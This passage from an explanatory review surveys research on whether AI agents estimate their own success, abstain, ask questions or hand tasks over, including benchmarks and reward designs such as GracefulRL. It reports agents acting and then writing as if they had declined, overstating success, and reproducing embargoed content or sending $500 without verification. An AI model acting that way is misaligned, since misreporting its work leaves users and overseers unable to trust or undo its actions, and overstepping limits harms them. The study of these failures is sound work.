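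Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the advance estimate of success was 45% because the model lacked the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a change that looked sound, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the solution failed. In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates for GPT's solutions than for Gemini's, so the estimates did not simply reflect a bias towards the reviewer's own model.

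Telling the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes made its forecast much more accurate. One change, which failed, added an identifier to a list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would leave the new field out of the result, and gave the change a 25% chance.

An instruction to find fault might also lower every estimate equally, which would improve the calibration of inflated estimates but not their discrimination. To separate these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for correct and incorrect solutions:

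- For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 11 points for correct solutions and 12 for incorrect ones.
- For Gemini, they fell by 5 and 18 points.
- For Claude, they fell by 8 and 16 points.

GPT's estimates shifted downwards, but its AUROC did not improve. The reviews by Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

For GPT, a simple rescaling reduced calibration error more than the new bug-finding prompt did. Platt scaling, which passes each estimate through an S-shaped curve fitted to known outcomes, cut the calibration error of the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-finding reviews had an error of 0.30. But a low calibration error doesn't show that the estimates distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, because giving every solution a 35% chance, GPT's overall success rate, would have an error of zero. That constant forecast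 would also have a Brier score of 0.23, better than the 0.31 of the bug-finding reviews. The other two models' estimates also all scored worse than a constant forecast at the model's own success rate.

Unlike rescaling, the bug-finding prompt doesn't require known outcomes, so the shop could use it right after a change of context. But if the prompt merely lowers the estimates, it helps only where they were too high. On the easier tasks in *MarketBench*, it would probably have made GPT-5.2's forecasts worse.

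### Newer models

Models released since mid-2026 still fail often enough for forecasts to matter. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved only 18.5% of long programming tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied ten recent models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on sequences of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one, and nobody told the agent whether that code was correct. The agents completed 66–84% of the individual requests, but on average only 51% of the sequences ended with code that passed every test.

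Cuadron and Gupta then had each model judge 2,180 finished programs, pairing every incorrect program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The judgements were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the incorrect programs, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The OpenAI models were mostly applying a stricter threshold rather than judging more accurately. No model's rate of accepting correct programs exceeded its rate of accepting incorrect ones by more than 15 percentage points, which corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.575.

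This is a harder test than Kaddour and colleagues' reviews. Since both programs in a pair answer the same request, a reviewer can't score well by recognising which requests are difficult. The incorrect programs were also submitted as finished by an agent, so the easiest mistakes to spot were probably already gone.

Requests that built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as requests that built on correct code. When the researchers told the agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired 28–60% of newly failing tests at the next opportunity, up from 8–30%, depending on the model. The agents could therefore have corrected many of their mistakes if they had recognised them.

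Newer models differ in whether they overestimate or underestimate their own performance. *AgentTime* (2026) compared models' estimates of their scores with their results on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both recognised that the work had gone badly, yet estimated scores of about 70% when the real ones were 7% and 14.5%.

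In one field, agents' reports on their finished work are almost always correct. *AutoformBench* (2026) had recent models express advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Of 2,969 reports of success or failure, 2,959 agreed with an independent check, and the other ten were all false claims of success. Many of the same models had been little better than chance at judging ordinary programs, so their accuracy here probably comes more from being able to run the Lean checker before reporting than from insight into their own abilities. The refund agent has no program that can check whether it has applied the consumer code correctly.

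### Puzzles beyond a model's ability

Real programming tasks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how a model responds to difficulty itself. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 10 and 25 can make 125 as (3 + 10/5) × 25. The puzzles were made harder by going from three numbers to eight. A player needs no specialist knowledge and can check an answer by working it out.

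Five open models almost never gave up on puzzles unprompted. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 expressed any doubt, and it did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Yet the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, got more than 65% of the hardest puzzles wrong. An explicit instruction to admit defeat made DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model decline more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never did. The instruction prevented fewer than 20% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles.

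To see whether a model declined the right puzzles, Guan and colleagues sampled several answers to each puzzle from Qwen3-32B and counted it as within the model's ability if more than half were correct. With the instruction, the model attempted a puzzle beyond its ability in 20% of all cases and declined one within its ability in 3.4%. As the puzzles got harder, the share it declined fell from 100% to about 30% among those beyond its ability and rose from zero to about 10% among those within it. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, its refusals on the hardest puzzles therefore had an AUROC of about 0.6. The perfect result on the easiest puzzles probably rests on few cases, since the model rarely failed them.

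Most of the futile attempts (57–68%, depending on difficulty) ended in an answer that looked valid but contained an error, such as using a number twice. When asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed it equals 0.3. The model had everything it needed to discover this mistake, unlike in the case of the payment tool that switched to cents without leaving a trace. In most other cases, the model kept trying new combinations without stopping. Attempts at puzzles beyond Qwen3-32B's ability used two to three times as many tokens as its refusals, so a long attempt was again a warning sign.

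Models from the same family respond more selectively when they have an alternative to saying they can't answer. In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3 models difficult science questions, which they could answer directly or research on the web first. The models chose to search 27–36 percentage points more often on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Their choices tracked their chances of success, though they may have been responding to how hard the questions looked.

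## Whether agents stop, ask or hand over

An unnecessary web search before answering does little harm. Unnecessary questions and handovers are more disruptive for the refund agent's users, because a question delays the customer and a handover takes up the clerk's time. To hold back successfully, the agent has to notice the problem, report it to someone who can help, and change course before it does damage. It can do any one of these without the others. For example, it might note in its reasoning that a claim cites a law it doesn't know and pay the claim anyway, or pay first and mention the law afterwards.

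The right response also depends on what the agent lacks. If a customer who bought two shirts asks for a refund on "the shirt", the agent lacks information and can get it by asking which shirt they mean. An agent that never learned the rules on hearing aids lacks the competence to decide a claim that depends on them. The customer can't help with that, so the agent should hand the claim to the clerk. Most benchmarks for agents test how they handle missing information. These benchmarks often use tasks that models can do once they have all the facts, so a good score doesn't show that an agent would recognise a task it can't do.

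### Pairs that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate 42 simulated environments and 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools, and the agent should carry out one and decline or ask about the other. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that the approved version of a legal document dates from 2024 and then write a briefing from it. The agent should decline or ask in the task where the official registry lists 2025.

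The pairs cover eight scenarios. An agent can spot five of them before it starts work: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, unusually high stakes, and a missing tool. The other three emerge during the work: a tool fails, two pieces of evidence conflict, or a new risk appears. In about half the pairs, the task is to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. In the rest, it is only to provide information. For the tasks that involve a change, a program checks whether the agent made it, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent declines or asks a question in its final message. The agent passes only if its actions and its message are both right.

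To score on a pair, an agent has to carry out the version it should and decline the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. If an agent ignores the details and acts with probability p, it gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. On a test made up only of impossible tasks, by contrast, an agent could get full marks by refusing everything.

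Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all available by May 2026, on pairs of tasks in which one version should be carried out and the other declined. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%, compared with an average of 45.7%. Gemini succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus succeeded on 76.5% and 79.0%. Treated as yes-or-no signals, both models' decisions have an AUROC of about 0.78, so the two models tell the versions apart about equally well and differ mainly in how cautious they are.

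The table shows the share of pairs that each model handled correctly. The figures in brackets cover only the pairs where the model completed the normal version, and show the share of these in which it also declined the altered version. This separates restraint from the ability to do the task.

| Model | All scenarios | Missing tool | Tool failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% (66%) | 97% (100%) | 49% (60%) |
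| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% (78%) | 80% (100%) | 66% (96%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% (60%) | 75% (78%) | 76% (93%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% (59%) | 54% (68%) | 58% (100%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% (50%) | 75% (86%) | 25% (31%) |

Missing tools were the easiest scenario, with an average score of 67% across models. An agent can discover the problem by comparing the request with its list of tools. Tool failures averaged 56%, but models scored low for different reasons. When GPT-5.2 had completed the normal version of a task, it always declined the version in which a tool failed. It lost its points on tasks whose normal version it hadn't completed. DeepSeek V3.2 mostly didn't decline when a tool failed. Conflicting evidence was the hardest scenario, with an average of 28%, which fits Kraishan's finding that agents react to error messages much more often than to wrong values.

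Some of these figures are imprecise because each model attempted each task only once and GPT-5.4 was both one of the models tested and the judge. The tasks seem sound. Three people rated 94–98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed.

### Cancelling the flight first

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. If the agent cancels first and finds no window seat, the traveller has no flight. If it checks for a seat first, the traveller still has the old ticket when the agent reports the problem. The agent recognises the same obstacle in both cases, and its final message may be equally honest. On a task of this type, Liu and colleagues found that seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

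Let the new seat be worth $20 to the traveller, let the loss of the flight cost $300, and suppose that a seat is available nine times in ten. Cancelling first is then worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −$12

on average, while looking first is worth 0.9 × 20 = $18. The agent makes the same lookup either way, so the $30 difference comes entirely from the order of the calls.

The shop could prevent this mistake without giving the agent better insight into its own abilities, by programming the payment tool to reject any refund until the agent has looked up the order and the returns policy. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, propose a more general checkpoint that blocks a call when the agent lacks a specification, a verification or the authority to act, and directs the agent to ask, check or hand over. Such checks work only for gaps that someone can define in advance.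 For example, a checkpoint can confirm that the agent has opened the consumer code, but not that it has understood the rules on hearing aids.

On the versions that agents should have declined, four outcomes were possible:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent declined or asked, and took no harmful action.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't say that it was declining, so the user had no idea what to do next.
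- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 2.6%, it went ahead and then wrote as if it had declined.

Agents rarely take an action and then claim that they did not, but this is dangerous because the user has no reason to undo the action. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten of the runs in which they should have left something unchanged.

In scenarios where the problem emerges during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool's output had already shown the agent the problem, so most were not due to a lack of evidence. Sometimes the agent acknowledged the problem and continued. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then reproduced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that the tool for verifying a transfer was missing and sent $500 anyway.

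Agents were also no more careful when they were about to change something. They correctly declined 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that involved only providing information. A mistaken payment usually does more harm than a mistaken summary, so an agent should be more confident before making a payment than before writing a summary, but these agents don't seem to adjust for the stakes.

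### What to ask

Declining is often a poor response when the user could supply the missing information. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests whether agents ask for it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. One database question, for example, asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent could question a language model acting as a colleague, which supplied a missing fact if the question targeted it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

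Agents usually have to start a task before they can discover these gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A refund agent that asks all its questions before opening the order would therefore miss many of the important ones.

The four main models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given every fact. They solved only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. The table gives the results for the database tasks.

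| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Questions on target | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |

On the software tasks, the same models fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 (29%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (27%), did somewhat better across both kinds of task.

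Ask-F1 combines the share of questions that hit a gap (P, for precision) with the share of gaps that the agent finds (R, for recall):

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. If it finds the same four with four questions, its Ask-F1 is 89%. The measure therefore penalises asking too few questions as well as too many, but it ignores how much harm each error does. If a question takes a customer ten seconds and a wrong refund costs the shop $1,930, the shop would accept many unnecessary questions to prevent one mistake.

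The fall in success rates also makes the agents look worse at judging what to ask than they are. An agent fails a task if it leaves even one gap open. If it found each gap 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all four gaps in a typical task in only 41% of attempts.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per database task, although the tasks had an average of four gaps, and mostly worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked between six and seven, but many were too broad to help. Claude more often noticed the problem but didn't act on it. Of 20 database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or invented something, it submitted eight despite explicit evidence that the result was wrong, although it could have asked for help.

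Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. A question earned 0.3 points if it addressed a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, the model also received points equal to the share of gaps it had found. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. On 30 new tasks of the same kind, each version found more gaps, asked more precise questions and solved more tasks. Each also improved on the other kind of task, though by less.

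Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself, not just habits specific to databases or software. That is possible, but 30 tasks are few, and the two settings had much in common. Every task contained at least three gaps, so the model could also have learned that something is always missing. The scoring also encouraged speculative questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, so a question raises the expected score if its chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%.

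The transfer also provides little evidence about how agents handle missing competence. Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that leading models could solve about 85% of the time when given all the facts. An agent trained this way might learn to ask which shirt the customer means but still guess when settling hearing-aid claims.

### Asking for caution in the prompt

The shop's engineers could tell the agent to hold back when it is unsure. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using school maths problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. These all have known answers, so the models could fail only through a lack of competence. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its expected score, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a deduction of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong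 answer.

The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while their error rates stayed above 10%. On the medical questions, none of them abstained, although they got 6–36% wrong. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, a model that answers 94% of questions correctly averages about −5 points per question (0.94 − 6), so it would have scored higher by never answering.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over no answer. Overconfidence could also lead a model to answer every question. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 100, a model should answer whenever it is more than 100/101, or about 99%, sure. A model that is 99.5% sure of everything therefore follows the instruction by answering every question. In the nine-contract experiment, models overestimated their success but mostly chose in line with their estimates, which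 supports this explanation.

The science questions also fit this explanation. They were much harder, and some models abstained more often under the penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them without a penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. But overconfidence can't explain every case. On one maths problem, DeepSeek-V3 recognised an ambiguity, weighed the five-point penalty and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then gave a wrong answer.

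Instructions have worked better when they named the possible responses. Unlu tested one model on 32 requests: four versions each of eight tasks like the revenue table described earlier. With an ordinary prompt, the model tried to answer 10 of the 24 requests that it should have queried or declined. When the prompt listed four actions (answer, clarify, request support, abstain), it tried to answer only two and chose the right alternative for the other 22. A longer checklist did no better. Asking for a confidence score along with the action stopped all the unjustified attempts, but the model then chose the right alternative for only 14 of the 24. The model answered all eight complete requests under every prompt, so it had not become cautious about everything.

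These results are an upper limit, because the model worked in a conversation that also contained the correct labels. The comparison may also be distorted, because a program classified the free-text replies to the ordinary prompt by looking for set phrases and counted any reply without one as an attempt to answer. Unlu also cites I-CALM, a study that found that the way a prompt frames confidence can change how readily a model abstains, without retraining.

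A reminder after a model has answered can also help. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave statistics about companies' use of AI that did not establish cause and effect to four recent models. When asked for an academic assessment, the models withheld a causal judgement 92–100% of the time. When asked for practical advice based on the same figures, they did so only 7–18% of the time. Okumura then asked them to reconsider from a causal perspective, and the caution returned in 71–100% of cases.

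The models could therefore recognise the weakness in the evidence, but usually didn't mention it to someone who wanted advice. The reminder is of limited use because it told the models where the weakness lay. The shop's engineers could write one about hearing aids only if they already knew that hearing aids were a problem. A causal claim was also unjustified in every scenario, so a model that became sceptical of all causal claims would have done equally well. Pairs like those in *AgentAbstain* would have exposed this blanket scepticism.

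Instructions seem to help most when they specify how to respond to a signal the model already has. To take a numerical penalty into account correctly, a model also has to estimate its own chance of success accurately. For the refund agent, "if you can't find the rule that applies, send the claim to the clerk" is therefore likely to work better than "a wrong refund costs 100 points". Neither instruction will help if the agent finds last year's rule and treats it as current.

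### When to hand over

An agent can also hand a task to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a reward that penalised wrong answers, which made them abstain more often. They then sent difficult maths problems to the model trained with the harshest penalty. If it abstained, the problem went to the model with the next harshest penalty, and so on through four models. The sequence got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A single model trained without a penalty also got 88.5% right, but got 11.4% wrong. The sequence needed an average of 1.53 attempts per problem, because the strictest models answered most of them.

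In that arrangement, each model finishes its attempt before the next one starts. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for handing over partway through. Let b be the agent's current estimate that its finished answer will be right, and q the chance that the expert will be right. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, h the cost of handing over, and w the cost of the work that the agent still has to do. The expected cost of handing over is h + (1 − q)L, and that of carrying on to the end is w + (1 − b)L. The agent should therefore hand over if

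b < q − (h − w)/L.

Suppose the clerk settles 95% of claims correctly, each claim takes $5 of the clerk's time, a wrong refund loses $100, and the agent has almost finished. The threshold is then 0.95 − $5/$100, or 0.90. If a wrong refund loses only $10, the threshold falls to 0.45. As before, the agent acts only when p exceeds the value of falling back, which is now calculated from the clerk's accuracy and cost.

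Early in a task, an agent following the rule hands over too readily, because the rule doesn't account for what the agent could learn by working a little longer. In Shaikh's simulation, a weaker model that would solve 60% of tasks alone could pass them to an expert that solves 90%. Under the simple rule, the model handed over 62% of tasks after the first of 40 steps and 68% by the end, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. Shaikh also computed the best policy by working backwards from the last step, so that each decision allowed for the evidence still to come. Under that policy, the model handed over only 40% of tasks, and 96.0% of the final answers were right, at a lower cost.

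Both policies depend on b, the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Shaikh proves that, under the simple rule, errors in b raise the expected cost by at most their average size times L, the loss from a failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, the loss is $100, and the agent estimates its chance at 0.95 when it is really 0.70. The agent keeps a claim that it should hand over, which raises the expected cost by (0.90 − 0.70) × $100, or $20. This is within the $25 limit for an error of 0.25. Agents as overconfident as those in the forecasting experiments would therefore keep many claims that they should hand to the clerk.

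Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer handover rule. When he made 30% of the weaker model's failures produce the same signals as its successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because those failures looked safe to keep.

Better calibration alone would not have solved this problem. Out of 100 tasks, 60 would succeed and 12 would be disguised failures, so 83% of the 72 promising cases are sound. A perfectly calibrated model would give all 72 an estimate of 0.83. That is above the simulation's final threshold of 0.75, so the model would keep all 72, including the 12 failures, because it lacks the discrimination to separate them from the successes. Calibration would matter if errors did more harm. With a loss ten times as large, the threshold would be about 0.89, and the calibrated model would hand over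 all 72.

Shaikh also tried a simpler version of the rule, with one fixed threshold, on 257 short Python tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of them and one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. Shaikh calculated the estimate b from the smaller model's token probabilities, using a formula fitted to tasks with known outcomes. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and together the two models solved 74.7%. Handing over a random 37% would have given about 69%, so using the estimate added between five and six percentage points. Stopping early also saved enough computation to offset what the larger model used.

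The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, or 56%, compared with 80.9% of tasks overall. A rule that uses the expert's overall success rate for q therefore overstates the benefit of handing over difficult tasks. Likewise, if the shop's clerk is also new to hearing aids and settles only half of those claims correctly, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The agent should still hand over claims that it has a 30% chance of settling correctly.

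## Training models to hold back when they would fail

The handover rule works only if the agent can estimate its own chance of success, and instructions don't give it that ability. The shop's engineers could instead train the agent on its own failures, so that it learns to hand over claims like the ones it got wrong. Training can easily change how often a model abstains. It is harder to make the model abstain on the claims it would get wrong, and harder still to make this carry over from claims about coats to claims about hearing aids.

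### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to both stages of a model's training. Pretraining makes errors unavoidable on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A large share of facts seen only once suggests that many others never appeared.

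This explains why a model lacks an answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to the way developers score models. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 60 correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. If only correct answers count, the second model wins by 70 points to 60, although it has given 30 wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first wins by 60 to 40.

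Most of the benchmarks developers compete on count only correct answers, so Kalai and colleagues want to change how they are scored. They expect little from adding a few separate tests for false statements, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. But this incentive can't fully explain why models guess. All developers face the same leaderboards, yet hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience* ranged from 4% to about 70% among leading models in November 2026.

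Reinforcement learning uses the same scoring to train the model directly. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, training reinforces lucky guesses but never abstentions. Developers train reasoning models largely with such rewards, so one would expect those models to abstain less.

Kirichenko and colleagues found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average across 20 datasets, even in subjects that the training had covered. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this figure averages only two pairs of models, each a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart.

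*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares six pairs of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each pair made up of a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. The models were given questions from *AbstentionBench* and school maths problems, some with a necessary number removed. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others. The non-reasoning versions were better at abstaining than at answering overall, a result driven by four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. Part of it may come from better answers rather than worse abstention, since such training can raise accuracy on answerable questions.

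The effect may therefore persist in newer open models, but the comparison included none of the leading commercial ones. In *AwarenessBench*, GPT-5 judged its own ability more accurately with reasoning than without, so the effect may not extend to every kind of recognition.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning at most, but carried on anyway. The researchers trained four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models answered questions with no missing information about as well as before.

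### Labels, penalties and stated confidence

An early remedy was to train models on examples of the abstentions developers wanted. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, first tests a model on questions with known answers. It labels those beyond the model's knowledge as questions to abstain on, then fine-tunes the model on these labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the labels describe the model as it was during the test. If the model later learns more about hearing aids, the old labels will still teach it to decline questions about them.

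Fine-tuning on examples can also teach a model to infer its limits from the wording of a question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about a scene, including some that the scene didn't contain enough information to answer. The fine-tuned models gave the same answer to a question whatever the scene showed. Simple classifiers that read only the question did just as well, because in many cases words such as "who" and "design" were enough to predict the correct response.

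Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the model's responses at each stage of training. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 0.5. Mohamadi and colleagues made small models abstain using penalties that work in the same way.

Rewards that sound similar can teach very different behaviour. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives a model 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and "I don't know" −1. A refund agent trained with this reward would learn to ask which shirt a customer means. But it would also learn to guess on hearing-aid claims, because those have correct answers and a wrong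 guess scores higher than admitting ignorance.

Another approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately and leaves the decision to abstain until later. In Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give the reward as

R = z − (z − q)²,

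where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81 points, but one with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer that is likeliest to be right and reporting its chances honestly.

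With RLCR, the shop can choose its own confidence thresholds after training, such as 0.9 for refunds and 0.6 for questions about sizes. However, the training can improve a model's confidence estimates while making its answers less accurate. When Arora and colleagues applied RLCR to a model with 4 billion parameters, its accuracy on competition maths peaked after about 400 steps and then fell, while its Brier score kept improving. A smaller model ended up using only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

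### How training collapses into never trying

A reward for falling back can teach a model to fall back every time. Arora and colleagues showed this with a small network trained to navigate a maze. Reaching the goal earned 1, returning to an easily reached safe square earned c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. With c at 0.4, two common reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO, taught the network to head for the safe square every time within a few training steps. In further tests with RLOO, every value of c from 0.3 upwards had the same effect. At 0.1, the network stopped falling back, and at 0.2 its success soon levelled off.

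The collapse has two causes. Early in training, most attempts fail, so falling back earns more reward. The network then falls back so often that it rarely makes a successful attempt, leaving almost no training signal to reverse this behaviour.

Both methods are policy gradients, which repeatedly adjust a model's weights in the direction that most increases its average reward. On one task, that average is

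P(success) + c × P(fallback).

Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment, shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes certain. For example, a minimal model might have one adjustable score for each outcome and turn the scores into probabilities. If it succeeds 1% of the time, errs 1% and falls back 98%, with c at 0.4, its average reward is 0.402. The gradient for the success score is the probability of success times the advantage of succeeding, 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), or about 0.006. Training therefore barely raises that score, even though success would earn far more than falling back.

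Developers often add a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour, but this may not prevent the problem. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows mathematically that the penalty can stop working in the same way. In the maze, rewarding the network for varying its actions did not help either.

### GracefulRL

Arora and colleagues' own method, GracefulRL, published in October 2026, replaces the average reward with

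(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

The first term rewards only success, and the second rewards anything except an error. When c is 0, only success counts, and when c is close to 1, almost all the weight is on avoiding errors. The logarithms keep the signal from vanishing when success is rare, because log P(success) falls towards minus infinity as P(success) approaches 0, and even a tiny increase in P(success) then raises it a lot. In the minimal model above, the push on the success score is about 0.59, a hundred times as large as before.

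A computer can't observe these probabilities directly, so the algorithm estimates them from repeated attempts:

1. The model makes N attempts at the same task.
2. A program classifies each attempt as a success, a fallback or an error, and counts the successes (S) and fallbacks (F).
3. Each success gets the weight (1 − c)/S + c/(S + F), each fallback gets c/(S + F), and each error gets 0. If there are no successes, the first part is left out.
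4. The program subtracts the average weight from each of them.
5. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts at one claim, with two successes, two handovers and four errors, and c is 0.4. Each success gets 0.6/2 + 0.4/4 = 0.4, each handover gets 0.4/4 = 0.1, and each error gets 0, so the average is 0.125. Plain rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 average 0.35. The table shows both sets of rewards after subtracting their averages, for this claim and for one on which the agent never succeeds.

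| Outcomes of eight attempts | Method | Success | Handover | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, 2 handovers, 4 errors | GracefulRL | +0.275 | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| | Plain rewards | +0.65 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| 2 handovers, 6 errors | GracefulRL | none | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| | Plain rewards | none | +0.30 | −0.10 |

Plain rewards make the agent more likely to hand over the first claim, while GracefulRL makes it slightly less likely to do so. Both methods make it more likely to hand over the second. GracefulRL therefore keeps the agent trying claims on which it sometimes succeeds and teaches it to hand over those on which it always fails.

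Plain rewards reinforce handing over when the success rate among real attempts is below c, the value of falling back. On the first claim, that rate is two in six, or 0.33. This rule is correct for an agent whose ability is fixed, since it should act only if its probability of success, p, exceeds c. But an agent in training may be about to improve, and it can't improve if it stops trying. If at least one attempt succeeds, GracefulRL reinforces handing over only when the share of attempts without an error is below c. On the first claim, that share is 0.5.

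The drawback is that GracefulRL tolerates some errors that the original reward would not. Suppose an agent can succeed at most one time in ten on a certain claim, and c is 0.8. To maximise the original reward, the agent should always hand the claim over. Setting the derivative of GracefulRL's objective to zero shows that the objective is highest when errors make up 1 − c, or 20%, of all outcomes, so the agent should attempt the claim about 22% of the time.

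GracefulRL can still collapse into falling back every time. The proof that its training signal survives assumes exact probabilities, but a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will usually have no successes in a sample of 32. In the maze with c at 0.8, the network learned to fall back every time when trained with 16 or 32 attempts per task, while 64 attempts preserved some successes. More caution therefore requires more computation. The full algorithm also adds a small constant to the denominators, which reduces the influence of rare lucky attempts but introduces a slight bias.

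### Fewer errors, and at what cost

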